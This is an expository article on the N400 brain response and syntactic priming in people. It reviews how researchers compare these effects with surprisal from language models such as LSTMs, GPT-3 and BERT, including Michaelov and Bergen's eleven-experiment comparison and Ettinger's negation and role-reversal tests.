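# The N400 and syntactic priming as tests of how far language models process language as people do

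## The N400, syntactic priming and how a language model is compared with people

The N400 and syntactic priming are two of the best-documented effects in psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people produce and understand language. The N400 is a brain response that is smaller when a word fits its context. Syntactic priming is the tendency to reuse a recently met sentence structure or to process it more easily. Since about 2015, researchers have run sentences from experiments on these effects through language models, programs that assign probabilities to words in context, to see whether the models show the same effects. How much a match would mean depends partly on what the effects are in people, and psychologists still disagree about that for both.

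### Recording an event-related potential

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage differences between points on the scalp over time. Beres (2017), in *Time is of the Essence*, describes the usual set-up, in which a participant wears 32, 64 or 128 electrodes on the head and views words or pictures on a screen. The electrodes pick up postsynaptic potentials, the comparatively slow voltage changes that arise where one neuron receives input from another. According to Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Prediction*, roughly 10 million neurons have to be active at once to produce a detectable signal at the scalp. EEG therefore shows the timing of brain activity very well but its location poorly.

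The response to one word is still too small to see in the raw recording, because the brain is doing so much else at the same time. Researchers extract it by averaging. They mark when each word appeared, cut out the stretch of recording around that moment, line up the stretches from all trials of one condition, and take the mean voltage at each time point. Activity unrelated to the word is positive on some trials and negative on others, so it tends to cancel. Averaging divides this random activity by the square root of the number of trials, so 40 trials leave about a sixth of it. The result is the event-related potential (ERP), the average voltage change that follows an event, in this case the appearance of a word. Its peaks are named for their polarity and rough timing. The N400 is a negative peak about 400 milliseconds after the word appears, and the P600 is a later positive peak, common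 after grammatical errors.

### The N400

Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard, at the University of California, San Diego, did not expect the N400. A senseless word is surprising, and surprising stimuli usually produce a positive wave, the P300. In the experiments reported in *Reading Senseless Sentences* (Kutas and Hillyard, 1980), each participant silently read 160 seven-word sentences, shown on a screen one word per second. In two experiments, a random quarter of the sentences ended in a word that was grammatical but out of place, as in "He spread the warm bread with socks." The mismatch was moderate in one experiment ("He took a sip from the waterfall") and strong in the other ("He took a sip from the transmitter"). In a third experiment, every ending made sense, but a quarter of the final words appeared in larger letters.

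The out-of-place words produced a negative wave that began at about 250 milliseconds and peaked at about 400. It was larger for strong mismatches than for moderate ones at all three electrodes. All 12 participants in the strong-mismatch experiment showed this wave, and at the central electrode the difference between senseless and sensible endings peaked at 9.6 microvolts. The large letters instead produced a series of positive peaks that lasted until about 560 milliseconds, so the N400 is not a general response to anything odd. The samples were small (11, 12 and 9 people), but the effect has held up, and Beres counts more than 1,000 studies that have used it as a measure.

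In 1984 Kutas and Hillyard recorded ERPs to the last words of sentences that all made sense, and found that the N400 was smaller the higher the word's cloze probability. Cloze probability is the share of people who supply a given word when asked to continue a sentence fragment. For example, if 80 people out of 100 complete "I take coffee with cream and ..." with "sugar", then "sugar" has a cloze probability of 0.8 there. Michaelov and colleagues cite correlations of −0.9 or stronger between cloze probability and N400 size. The 1984 result made it harder to maintain Kutas and Hillyard's earlier suggestion that the N400 might be the trace of a "second look" at a word that had interrupted reading, because a reader has no reason to take a second look at a sensible word that is only somewhat less expected.

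Most researchers now treat a large N400 as the default and ask what reduces it. A word elicits a large N400 when it appears alone or in a sentence that gives it no support, and the response shrinks as support increases. It does not grow when the word contradicts a specific prediction. Michaelov and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences. "The bill was due at the end of the hour" leads readers to expect "month", while "He kicked himself when he realized that he forgot the key" leads them to expect nothing in particular. Both final words are unlikely, and they elicit N400s of similar size, although only "hour" appears in place of a strongly expected word. For this reason Michaelov and Bergen (2020), in *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, warn against treating the N400 as a general measure of prediction error.

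In the 1980 contrast, "transmitter" was a worse fit than "waterfall" and had the larger N400, plausibly because "sip" lends some support to a word for water and none to a word for radio equipment. That support would reduce the response to "waterfall", so the contrast need not be a counterexample.

Violated predictions do affect other parts of the ERP. *Probing Prediction‐Related Processes in Language Using an EEG Word Stem Completion Paradigm* summarises evidence that a plausible but unexpected word in a strongly constraining sentence elicits a positive response over the front of the scalp, between about 600 and 1,000 milliseconds. A model measure that matches the N400 therefore does not necessarily match the brain's other responses to an unexpected word.

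Researchers agree less on why context shrinks the N400. On one account, readers predict, so features of the coming word are already active when it arrives. On another, the meanings of earlier words are still active, and a new word that shares features with them takes less work to process, without any prediction. Some researchers think both happen. Because likely words are often related in meaning to the words before them, the two accounts imply the same result for most sentences, and researchers need specially designed materials to distinguish them.

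### Syntactic priming

Syntactic priming, which many papers call structural priming, concerns the form of a sentence. English often allows two forms for one event. "Gave the man the book" is a double-object (DO) dative and "gave the book to the man" is a prepositional-object (PO) dative, which some papers abbreviate as PD. Kathryn Bock devised the standard experiment in 1986. As Pickering (2002) describes it, speakers believed they were taking a memory test, in which they alternately repeated sentences and described pictures. The sentence they repeated, the prime, might be "A rock star sold some cocaine to an undercover agent" or its DO counterpart. The picture that followed, the target, was unrelated to the prime in meaning and could be described in either form. Speakers tended to use the form they had just repeated.

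Two other features of priming matter for the comparison with models. Priming is considerably stronger when the prime and target share words, especially the verb (the lexical boost). It is also stronger when the prime's structure is less expected (the inverse frequency effect). English speakers use the active far more than the passive, so a passive prime should shift later choices more than an active one. Expectations also depend on the verb. If a verb mostly takes the DO form, a PO prime with that verb is less expected and should have a larger effect than a DO prime.

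Psychologists have offered two main explanations of syntactic priming. One is short-lived activation, in which using a structure leaves its mental representation slightly more active, making the structure easier to select again until the activation fades. The other is implicit learning, a lasting adjustment that the speaker is unaware of. A computer model that Franklin Chang, Gary Dell and Kathryn Bock published in 2006 predicts each word of the prime, compares the prediction with the actual word, and changes its connections slightly to reduce the error. Those changes are still in place when the target arrives. This explains the inverse frequency effect, because a less expected structure causes a larger error and therefore a larger adjustment. Activation has no built-in link to error, but it easily explains the lexical boost if repeating a verb revives the memory of the sentence that contained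 it.

Delay should separate the two explanations, since activation fades and learning persists. Bock and Griffin (2000), in *The Persistence of Structural Priming*, put unrelated sentences between the prime and the picture to be described. In their first experiment, with 72 students, passives and PO datives made up 55 per cent of the scorable descriptions after a prime of the same form and 48 per cent after a prime of the alternative form. The gap was 5 percentage points with no intervening sentence, 8 with one and 7 with two. In the second experiment, the gap for datives was 12 points with no intervening sentence, 7 with four and 10 with ten. The gap for passives and actives was less consistent, at 16, −5 and 5 points. Even with no intervening sentence, about nine seconds passed between the start of the prime and the start of the description. In an influential model of speech errors that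 Bock and Griffin discuss, activation is gone after two seconds.

*Syntactic priming in spoken production* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2000) contrasts the ten-sentence result with an earlier finding that priming in written sentence completion faded after a single intervening sentence. In later work by Robert Hartsuiker and colleagues, priming between sentences with different verbs survived intervening material, but the lexical boost quickly disappeared. People with anterograde amnesia, who soon forget the prime sentence, also show priming, which supports learning as the explanation for the part of the effect that does not depend on shared words. Both mechanisms may well contribute, each to a different part of the measured effect.

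Nearly all of these results come from production. In comprehension measures such as reading times, priming is less dependable and often appears only when prime and target share a verb. This complicates the comparison with models, because researchers usually measure the probability a model assigns to a target sentence chosen in advance. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Structural Persistence in Language Models* that this procedure is closer to comprehension than to free production.

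### What priming can reveal about representations

Many researchers are interested in priming mainly as a tool for studying mental representation. *An experimental approach to linguistic representation* (Branigan and Pickering, 2017) argues that if processing one stimulus affects the processing of another, the two share some aspect of their mental representation. If sentence B affects sentence A more than sentence C does, then A's representation is more like B's. If hearing about a rock star's drug deal affects how speakers then describe a teacher with an apple, the effect must come from something more abstract than words or events, because the two sentences share neither. Branigan and Pickering conclude that people represent syntax separately from words, meaning and sound.

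Everything hangs on ruling out the alternatives, and over the years experimenters have worked through a list of them.

- **Repeated function words.** PO datives often share the word "to", and speakers might simply be repeating it. Bock found in 1989 that "The secretary baked the cake for her boss" also primes descriptions with "to".
- **Rhythm.** "Susan brought a book to Stella" primes PO datives. "Susan brought a book to study" has a similar rhythm and nearly the same words but another structure, and it does not.
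- **Meaning.** The PO and DO forms describe the same picture. Dutch speakers also repeat the order of auxiliary and main verb ("was blocked" or "blocked was"), a choice that makes no difference to meaning.
- **Event roles.** Speakers might be repeating the order "thing transferred, then recipient". Yet Bock and Helga Loebell found that "The wealthy widow drove an old Mercedes to the church", where the church is a destination, primes PO datives as well as a sentence in which she gives the car to the church.

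The evidence on event roles is weaker than it looks, because recipients and destinations may belong to one broad role, the endpoint of a movement (Ziegler and Snedeker, 2018). The driving sentence and the giving sentence would then share their roles as well as their syntax, while the baseline DO sentence differs from both. We would therefore expect equal priming whether it comes from shared syntax or shared roles.

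Martin, Huettig and Nieuwland (2017), in *Can structural priming answer the important questions about language?*, object that priming gives no direct view of representations, and that the implicit memory behind it may differ from what people use when they speak or read. Meyer (2017), in *Structural priming is not a Royal Road to representations*, also doubts that priming provides direct evidence about stored linguistic knowledge. Branigan and Pickering themselves accept that one rare structure might make another easier to process merely because both are rare, though they think careful experiments could distinguish this from structural priming. These objections also apply to language models, for which the simplest alternative explanations are an even greater concern. A model that had learned only that the word "to" tends to recur would make a PO sentence more probable after another PO sentence,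 without representing datives at all.

### Language models and surprisal

The language models discussed here take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text.

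A recurrent network processes text one token at a time. At each step it updates its hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers, so an earlier word can affect a later prediction only through that state. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks are a common type, with extra components that control what the state keeps and discards.

A transformer avoids this bottleneck by keeping a separate list of numbers for each token in its input. In each layer, a calculation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each list, in proportions that depend on the text. A word from several sentences back remains directly available if it is within the context window, the stretch of text the model can take in at once. GPT-3, which Michaelov and colleagues used for their N400 experiment, is a transformer that draws only on preceding text.

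To compare such a model with a brain response, researchers usually convert the probability of a word into its surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability given the preceding words:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Surprisal calculated with a base-2 logarithm is measured in bits. A word with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 0.01 has 6.64 bits. Halving the probability adds one bit, so a drop from 0.02 to 0.01 raises surprisal as much as a drop from 1 to 0.5. Some papers use the natural logarithm, which only multiplies all values by 0.693.

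When a model splits a word into several tokens, the word's probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. Suppose a word has two tokens, the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.5 given the first. The word's probability is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and its surprisal is 3.32 bits, the sum of the tokens' surprisals of 2.32 and 1 bits. Researchers calculate the probability of a target sentence after a prime in the same way.

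Surprisal suits comparison with the N400 because it depends only on the probability of the word that came, not on how the remaining probability is spread over other words. For example, one context might give one word a probability of 0.9 and ten others 0.01 each, while another gives a hundred words 0.01 each. A word with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 6.64 bits in both contexts, but the entropy, which is the average surprisal over all possible next words, is 0.80 bits in the first and 6.64 in the second. The contexts for "hour", where "month" was expected, and "key", where no particular word was expected, differ in much the same way, yet the two words produce similar N400s. Michaelov and Bergen use this parallel to explain why surprisal predicted the N400 better than entropy did in earlier studies by Stefan Frank and colleagues.

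### Two ways to make the comparison

One kind of study reuses the sentences from a human experiment. Researchers compute the model's surprisal for the critical word in each sentence and test whether it differs between conditions in the same direction as the N400 did. If "socks" elicits a larger N400 than "butter" after "He spread the warm bread with", it should also have a higher surprisal. Michaelov and Bergen favour this design because the experimenters deliberately changed one thing, so a matching difference can be attributed to that change. However, the design mostly tests the direction of a difference, not its size. Given enough sentences, a difference of a fraction of a bit can be as statistically significant as a difference of ten bits, even if the corresponding N400 effects are equally large.

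In another kind of study, researchers fit a regression, an equation that predicts the N400 to each word, or on each trial, from the word's surprisal and other variables. They then measure how much worse the prediction becomes without surprisal. This method uses the sizes of the responses and can compare several predictors on the same data. Michaelov and colleagues, for example, entered surprisal, cloze probability, plausibility ratings and measures of semantic similarity. But a model that had learned little beyond word frequency would still correlate with the brain data, because frequent words have smaller N400s and also tend to have lower surprisal. A good average fit can also hide a complete failure on some construction that is rare in the test sentences. The regression and the repeated experiment are therefore most useful together.

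### Output, representations and mechanism

If a model's results vary across conditions as the human results do, the most modest conclusion is that the two share an output pattern: conditions that reduce the N400 also reduce surprisal, or a PO prime makes a PO target more likely in the model, as it does in people. This is enough for some purposes. Michaelov and colleagues use surprisal to measure how predictable a word is, and do not propose language models as models of cognition. A close fit would be evidence that the N400 follows the probability of words, however the model arrived at its estimate.

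Showing that a model and a person have the same representations takes more evidence, for example that both encode the PO dative as a structure apart from the words in it. Priming is more useful than the N400 here, because researchers have spent decades trying to rule out repeated words, meanings and rhythms as explanations for it in people, and they can use the same controls in the sentences they give a model. Sinclair and colleagues hope to learn about a model's internal states from its behaviour in this way. The inference is indirect, as it is with people, but with a model researchers can also measure or alter the internal states themselves.

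The strongest conclusion would be that the same mechanism produces the effect in people and in models. Michaelov and Bergen make a limited case for this in recurrent networks, which resemble people in taking words one at a time, predicting upcoming words, and having more trouble with material from further back. But these similarities are in general design, and a particular effect could still arise differently. In priming, for example, the mechanisms may correspond only loosely. Experimenters can put the prime in the model's input, where it influences the target without changing the model's weights, or train the model further on the prime, which does change them. Sinclair and colleagues liken the first method to residual activation in people, while earlier researchers treated the second as a form of implicit learning. But activation in people is thought to fade within seconds, whereas a transformer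 keeps every word of the prime available until it drops out of the context window.

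## Eleven N400 experiments run through two recurrent networks

Surprisal correlates with the N400 even in ordinary prose. For *The ERP response to the amount of information conveyed by words* (2015), Frank, Otten and colleagues recorded EEG from 24 people who read 205 sentences from three little-known novels, one word at a time. The sentences contained no grammatical errors or senseless words, and the researchers did not alter them to vary any particular property. After excluding the first and last words of sentences and a few other cases, they had 31,997 measurements, each of one reader's response to one word.

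The surprisals came from three kinds of model. An n-gram model estimates the probability of a word from the few words just before it (three, in a 4-gram model), using counts of short sequences in its training text. A recurrent network uses the whole sentence so far. A phrase-structure grammar assigns possible tree structures to the sentence and derives word probabilities from them. With all three, words with higher surprisal had larger N400s. Because Frank and colleagues were testing four measures of information on six ERP components, they looked for relationships in half of the readers and tested the candidates on the other half. Only the relationship between surprisal and the N400 held in the second half. Their regression already accounted for word frequency, so the relationship can't be only an effect of frequency. Surprisal also fit the N400 better, almost steadily, as the models became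 better at predicting the sentences, which would be hard to explain if some unrelated property of the words were responsible.

The effect was small, though. The N400 differed by about 1 microvolt over the full range of surprisal, whereas experiments with specially written sentences usually find a difference of about 4 microvolts between likely and unlikely last words.

A correlation over thousands of words also does not show which of their properties produce it. In a novel, likely words tend to be typical of the events in the story, related in meaning to the words around them, and grammatical. Function words such as "the" and "of" have lower surprisal and smaller N400s than content words, and this difference produced part of the correlation. Among function words alone, Frank and colleagues found no reliable effect. The best overall fit came from a 4-gram model, which estimates the probability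 of "book" after "The student is going to the library to borrow a" from only the words "to borrow a". So a model can fit the N400 over ordinary sentences without using most of the context.

### The sentences and the networks

Michaelov and Bergen therefore asked which of the manipulations that change the N400 also change surprisal. They used the English sentences from eleven experiments published in six papers, with more than 100 sentences in each set. Allyson Ettinger and colleagues had tried a similar approach in 2016 with 40 sentences from one study. Most other researchers who modelled the N400 with neural networks had built some representation of meaning into the training and tested the networks on sentences made up for the purpose.

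Both of Michaelov and Bergen's networks are LSTMs that other researchers had already trained and released. The smaller one, from 2018, is by Kristina Gulordava and colleagues, who trained it on 90 million tokens. It has two hidden layers of 650 units each and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The larger one, from 2016, is by Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues, who trained it on 1 billion tokens. Its layers have 8,192 and 1,024 units, and its vocabulary has 793,471 words. The field has since moved on to transformers such as GPT-3, but later researchers have returned to several of the same problems, including quantifiers and negation.

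Michaelov and Bergen treated a difference in surprisal between conditions as significant when p was below 0.05, and compared the resulting pattern with the published N400 pattern.

| Example sentences | N400 in people | Surprisal in the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors accuse defendants / sheriffs of committing a crime | Smaller for "defendants" | Lower for "defendants" |
| Most / few prosecutors accuse defendants / sheriffs | Smaller for "defendants", but less so after "few" | Lower for "defendants", with no significant change after "few" |
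| Prosecutors often / rarely accuse defendants / sheriffs | Smaller for "defendants", but less so after "rarely" | Lower for "defendants", with no significant change after "rarely" |
| The pizza was too hot to eat / chew; The paint turned out to be the wrong color / consistency | Smallest for the best endings ("eat", "color"), larger for related "chew", largest for unrelated "consistency" | Larger network: same order. Smaller network: lowest for the best endings, no difference between related and unrelated |
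| The student is going to the library to borrow a book / page / hook / sofa (500 ms per word) | Smallest for "book", then "page"; "hook" and "sofa" alike | Same order |
| The same sentences (700 ms per word) | As above, but "hook" also reduced in very predictable sentences | Same order as above |
| The aunt heard that she / he had won the lottery | No difference at the pronoun; at the last word, larger after "he" only in readers who took the sentence as ungrammatical | Higher for "he"; no difference at the last word |
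| The boat sailed down the river and sank / coughed during the storm | Larger for "coughed", and again at the last word | Higher for "coughed", and again at the last word |
| The chef entrusted the recipe to relatives / to carrots / relatives / carrots before he left Italy | Smallest for "to relatives"; "to carrots" not significantly different from "relatives" or "carrots" without "to" | Lowest for "to relatives"; "carrots" without "to" higher than "to carrots" |
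| The murder had been witnessed; The bystanders had been witnessing; The murder had been witnessing | Smaller for "witnessed" than for "bystanders … witnessing"; no other significant difference | Lowest for "witnessed", then "bystanders … witnessing", then "murder … witnessing" |
| As above, with The unpleasant cough syrup was witnessing | Larger for "cough syrup … witnessing" than for either sentence about the murder | Highest for "cough syrup … witnessing", then "murder … witnessing", then "witnessed" |

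Michaelov and Bergen report that surprisal matched the N400 in the majority of cases. This is true of individual differences between conditions, but both networks reproduced the full human pattern, as Michaelov and Bergen describe it, in only four of the eleven experiments: the plain "defendants" sentences, the two "book" experiments and the boat sentences. The two "book" experiments used identical sentences at different reading speeds, so for a network they are one test.

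### Typical, related and senseless words

The networks did best where sentences differed in how well a word fit the meaning. In the sentences from Thomas Urbach and Marta Kutas's 2010 paper, prosecutors accuse either defendants or sheriffs. Both are acceptable, but defendants are more typical, and both networks assigned lower surprisal to the typical nouns. Lee Osterhout and Linda Mobley's 1995 materials include nonsense, such as a boat that coughs. Surprisal rose at "coughed" and again three words later at "storm", although "storm" ends both versions of the sentence. The odd verb had a lingering effect in people too.

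The "book" sentences come from Ito, Corley and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting form and meaning*. They wrote 160 sentences, each with a highly predictable word (average cloze probability 0.8), and replaced that word with one related in meaning ("page"), one similar in form ("hook") or an unrelated one ("sofa"). Twenty-four people took part in each experiment. None of the replacements makes much sense, yet "page" elicited a smaller N400 than "sofa". Ito and colleagues argue that prediction had already activated parts of the meaning of "book", some of which "page" shares.

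Both networks also assigned lower surprisal to "page" than to "sofa". However, "page" is related to "library" and "student" as well as to "book", and people rated the sentences with related words about 0.15 points more plausible on a five-point scale. In the human data, the best argument for prediction is that relatedness mattered more when the missing word was easier to guess. At the faster speed, relatedness reduced the N400 by 2.3 microvolts in the more predictable half of the sentences and by 0.75 in the other half, although the halves did not differ in plausibility. Michaelov and Bergen do not report the same split for the networks. The lower surprisal of "page" could therefore reflect its link to "book", to the earlier words, or to both.

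Michaelov and Bergen's summary leaves out a small failure of the networks, which involves words similar in form to the expected one. When readers had 700 milliseconds per word, "hook" also elicited a smaller N400 than "sofa", but only in sentences that made "book" very predictable. The networks showed no significant difference between the two kinds of word over the full set. They assign probabilities to whole words, so the letters that "hook" shares with "book" give it no direct advantage.

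Only the larger network separated related from unrelated words in the sentences from Kutas (1993). People show this difference reliably. According to Ito and colleagues, Kutas presented the words at four speeds, from 100 to 1,150 milliseconds per word, and related endings had smaller N400s at every speed. The smaller network gave related and unrelated endings similar surprisal (p = 0.820), which is odd, because it did separate "page" from "sofa". One possible reason is that "page" and "sofa" complete the same sentence, while "chew" and "consistency" complete different ones, so differences between the sentences add noise. The larger network had more units, more training text and a bigger vocabulary, but two networks are too few to show which of these helped.

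### "Few" and "rarely"

"Few prosecutors accuse defendants" is an odd claim, because accusing defendants is what prosecutors do. A reader who took full account of "few" would expect "defendants" less than after "most". Urbach and Kutas found that "few" had only a partial effect on the N400. Typical nouns such as "defendants" still produced smaller N400s than atypical ones, but the difference was smaller than after "most". They got the same result when they put the quantifying word nearer the noun, as in "Prosecutors rarely accuse defendants".

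In the networks, the surprisal of typical nouns did not differ significantly between "most" and "few" (p = 0.107 in the smaller network and 0.249 in the larger one) or between "often" and "rarely" (p = 0.367 and 0.283). Michaelov and Bergen suggest that the processes behind the N400 may involve a more explicit representation of quantity than surprisal can capture.

The evidence is not very firm for either the networks or people. "Few" raised the smaller network's surprisal when typical and atypical nouns were taken together (p < 0.001), but Michaelov and Bergen set this result aside because it did not appear in the larger network, or with "rarely" in either. In people, the effect of "few" on the difference between typical and atypical nouns depended on electrode position on the scalp and was not significant overall. The significant human result came from a separate test on typical nouns alone.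 The comparison depends on whether "few" narrows the gap between "defendants" and "sheriffs", which a test on "defendants" alone cannot show, because surprisal could rise equally for both nouns and leave the gap unchanged.

### Grammatical errors and mismatched pronouns

The networks showed too small an effect with quantifiers, but with grammatical problems they showed a larger effect than the N400 does. The clearest case comes from *The independence of combinatory semantic processing* (Kim and Osterhout, 2005), whose sentences include "The hearty meal was devouring the kids." The grammar makes the meal the eater, which is nonsense, so we would expect a large N400 at "devouring". In the first experiment, 24 students read such sentences among normal ones and judged whether each was acceptable. They accepted the anomalous ones only 2 per cent of the time, so they noticed the problem. But the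 verbs elicited a P600, the response typical of grammatical errors, and no larger N400 than in normal sentences.

Kim and Osterhout attribute this to what they call semantic attraction. A meal is such a natural thing to devour that readers take it as the thing being devoured despite the grammar, so the verb seems to have the wrong ending, "-ing" instead of "-ed". The same applies to "The murder had been witnessing", since people witness murders. In the second experiment, a subject with no such link to the verb, as in "The unpleasant cough syrup was witnessing", did produce a larger N400.

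Surprisal followed part of this pattern. Both networks gave "witnessing" a lower surprisal after a related subject (the murder) than after an unrelated one (the cough syrup). But surprisal after the related subject was still higher than in either kind of normal sentence (p < 0.001 for every comparison), whereas the N400 showed no such increase.

The networks' surprisal also differed from the N400 on the pronoun sentences. After "The aunt heard that", both networks gave "he" a higher surprisal than "she", reasonably, since the next pronoun will often refer to the aunt. Osterhout and Mobley found no N400 difference at the pronoun. A later ERP study, *Who's he?*, did find a brain response to the mismatch. In each of its three experiments, which used sentences such as "The aunt found out that he had won the lottery", the mismatched pronoun elicited a sustained negative shift over the front of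 the scalp. In one of them, some readers with lower reading-span scores showed a P600, which Osterhout and Mobley had also found in people who judged such sentences to be wrong. The networks' surprisal therefore reflects that people find "he" unusual there, but it does not distinguish this kind of unusualness from the kind that enlarges the N400.

In the sentences about the chef, from a 1998 paper by Kim Ainsworth-Darnell and colleagues, "to carrots" is wrong in meaning, "relatives" without "to" is wrong in grammar, and "carrots" without "to" is wrong in both. The N400 was larger for all three than for "to relatives", but the researchers found no significant difference between the word that was wrong in both ways and the one that was wrong only in meaning. Both networks assigned higher surprisal to the word with both problems than to the one wrong only in meaning (p < 0.001). This follows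 from their training, because carrots are an unlikely recipient and a noun is unlikely straight after "recipe", so a word with both problems is less probable than a word with one.

### Comparing patterns of significance

Michaelov and Bergen count a match when the same differences are significant in people and in a network. This is a weakness for both the successes and the failures, because an effect can be significant in one set of data and not in another even if the two effects do not differ reliably in size. In the data of Ito and colleagues, for example, the reduction of 2.3 microvolts for "page" in the more predictable sentences was significant and the reduction of 0.75 microvolts in the others was not, but the difference between the two reductions was not significant when tested directly (p = 0.06).

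The chef sentences show that the scoring can be arbitrary. When Michaelov and Bergen compared a word wrong only in meaning with a word wrong only in grammar, the larger network gave p = 0.056. That counts as no difference, which agrees with the human result, but a slightly smaller p-value would have counted as a failure to agree.

Null results in people need even more care, because EEG recordings are noisy, whereas a network gives the same surprisal every time and its results vary only with the sentences. Darnell, in *Discriminating Between Syntactic and Semantic Processing*, describes an experiment with the same four-way design as the chef sentences. Thirty-two students each read 40 critical sentences, 10 in each condition. Averaging only 10 trials leaves about a third of the random activity in each person's result. If the 1998 experiment was of similar size, it could easily have missed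 a modest extra increase for words that were wrong in both ways. The human result was also less settled than one row of a table suggests. Darnell reported a P600 for the missing "to" and an N400 for the senseless noun, while the 1998 paper, as Michaelov and Bergen report it, found an enlarged N400 for the missing "to" as well.

Low power is a less convincing explanation for the lack of a larger N400 in "The murder had been witnessing", because much the same procedure did detect one in the cough syrup example. Two other research groups had also found P600s and no larger N400 for similar sentences, one in Dutch and one in English ("For breakfast, the eggs would only eat"). The P600 may have kept an increase in the N400 from showing up in the average, because voltages add up at the scalp and a positive wave can cancel part of a negative one. Kim and Osterhout put the start of the P600 at about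 500 milliseconds and measured the N400 between 400 and 600, so the two could have overlapped for half of that time.

A more direct test would be to predict the N400 from both surprisal and experimental condition in one regression, and check whether condition still has an effect when surprisal is equal. This works best with single-trial recordings, which later researchers have used.

Michaelov and Bergen conclude that exposure to language alone cannot fully account for the N400, and that a model also needs some looser spread of activation between related words. For example, it could weight its predictions by how similar each word is to the combined meaning of the words so far. "Witnessing" would then become less surprising after "murder", whatever the grammar. This might well fix the failures with event roles and grammar. It would do little to fix the failure with "few", because "defendants"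 is just as closely related to "prosecutors" and "accuse" after "few" as after "most". The conclusion is also too general to rest on a test of two LSTMs, especially since the larger one succeeded on Kutas's sentences where the smaller one failed.

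## Negation, role reversal and related but wrong words

For most sentences, a small N400 and a favourable judgement go together, so a model can match both. The sentences about few prosecutors and witnessing murders were exceptions. On reflection, people judged them more harshly than the N400 suggested, so a model cannot match both measures on such sentences.

### Where the N400 and judgement disagree

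Ira Fischler and colleagues published an influential experiment on negation in 1983. After "A robin is a", the true ending "bird" elicited a smaller N400 than the false ending "tree". After "A robin is not a", "bird" makes the sentence false and "tree" makes it true, but "bird" still elicited the smaller N400. The response reflected how closely the ending was related to "robin", regardless of whether the sentence was true.

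But hardly anyone would have reason to say that a robin is not a tree. In 2008 Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg tested negated sentences that people might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". Words that made these sentences false elicited larger N400s than words that made them true, as in affirmative sentences. When the negation was less natural, as in "Vitamins and proteins aren't very bad", true and false words elicited similar N400s. Negation can therefore affect the N400 when there is a reason to use it, and Fischler's result does not show that the brain always processes "not" too late to affect the N400.

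The main materials for role reversal come from a 2016 paper by Wing-Yee Chow and colleagues. They compared "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served" with a version that swaps "customer" and "waitress", so that the customer serves the waitress. "Served" elicited similar N400s in both. People do notice the difference when they have time to think. When they completed the sentence fragments themselves, the verb's cloze probability was 0.233 higher on average in the appropriate order. Replacing a noun did change the N400 to "hired", which fits "which illustrator the author had" better than "which readers the author had". The response at 400 milliseconds therefore depends on who is involved, but hardly on their roles. *Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) notes that reversed sentences do elicit a P600.

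The third kind of sentence ends in a word that is plainly wrong but related to the context, like "page" in place of "book" in Ito and colleagues' sentences. Ross Metusalem and colleagues (2012) used short stories, including one about a mountain biker who hits a tree and is lucky to have been wearing his "helmet". They replaced "helmet" with "dirt" or "table". Nobody offered either word as a completion, but "dirt" elicited a smaller N400. In a 2019 experiment by Katherine DeLong and colleagues, a commuter drives to work in her "car", "brakes" or "poetry", and "brakes" elicited a smaller N400 than "poetry". Here the N400 differs between words that people judge to be almost equally wrong, rather than contradicting their judgement.

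### Ettinger's tests of BERT

In *What BERT Is Not*, Ettinger (2020) chose materials from three human studies because the N400 did not match people's considered responses to them. She wanted to know what information BERT uses in its predictions, not whether it processes language as people do. She reasoned that distinctions with little effect on the N400 might also be hard for a model that predicts words.

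BERT is a transformer trained to fill in masked words from the text on both sides. Ettinger tested a base version with 110 million parameters and a large one with 340 million. The masked word always came at the end of the sentence, so the text to its right showed only that the sentence had ended.

Besides Chow's role reversals and Fischler's negations, she used two-sentence stories from a 1999 study by Kara Federmeier and Marta Kutas. In one, a man can't get the red colour off his face after a kiss, and asks the woman to stop wearing "that lipstick". The wrong endings are "mascara", from the same category as "lipstick", and "bracelet", from a different one.

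Ettinger measured accuracy by how often the expected word was BERT's top prediction or among its top five. She measured sensitivity by how often BERT assigned a higher probability to a good completion than to a bad one. For role reversal, she compared the probability of the same verb in the two word orders.

| Measure (per cent of cases) | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|
| Stories: expected word is the top prediction | 23.5 | 35.3 |
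| Stories: expected word is in the top five | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| Stories: expected word more probable than both wrong words | 73.5 | 79.4 |
| Stories: the same, by more than 0.01 | 44.1 | 58.8 |
| Roles: expected verb is the top prediction | 14.8 | 13.6 |
| Roles: expected verb is in the top five | 27.3 | 37.5 |
| Roles: verb more probable in the appropriate order | 75.0 | 86.4 |
| Roles: the same, by more than 0.01 | 31.8 | 43.2 |
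| "A robin is a …": category is in the top five | 100 | 100 |
| "A robin is a …": true word more probable than false | 100 | 100 |
| "A robin is not a …": true word more probable than false | 0 | 0 |

On the stories, BERT usually favoured the right word, but often by a tiny margin, whereas people's cloze probabilities for right and wrong words differed by about 0.74. Some failures show that it had not connected the two sentences. When Pablo wanted to cut lumber for shelves and asked to borrow something from his neighbour, the large version's top predictions were "car", "house" and "room". These scores are for models from 2018 and are now mainly useful for showing how the comparison works.

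### Negation

After "A robin is not a", the large version's top two predictions were "robin" and "bird". In all 18 negated sentences, both versions gave the false ending a higher probability than the true one. This is in the same direction as Fischler's N400 result, but it means both versions also failed to predict the true sentences.

A model can give "tree" a low probability without making a mistake, because people rarely write that a robin is not a tree. "Bird" would also be acceptable if the text could go on, as in "a robin is not a bird of prey". But Ettinger put a full stop after the gap, so "bird" makes the sentence false.

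Ettinger also tested BERT on sixteen contexts from Nieuwland and Kuperberg. In the natural negated sentences, the base version favoured the true word 87.5 per cent of the time and the large version 100 per cent, which agrees with both people's N400s and their judgements. In the less natural negated sentences, both versions favoured the false word every time. This matches neither people's judgements nor their N400s, which were similar for true and false words. Each percentage is based on only about eight contexts. Ettinger suspects that BERT succeeded on the natural sentences because such statements are more frequent in its training text. If so, the contrast with people is not very sharp, since people also hear natural statements more often.

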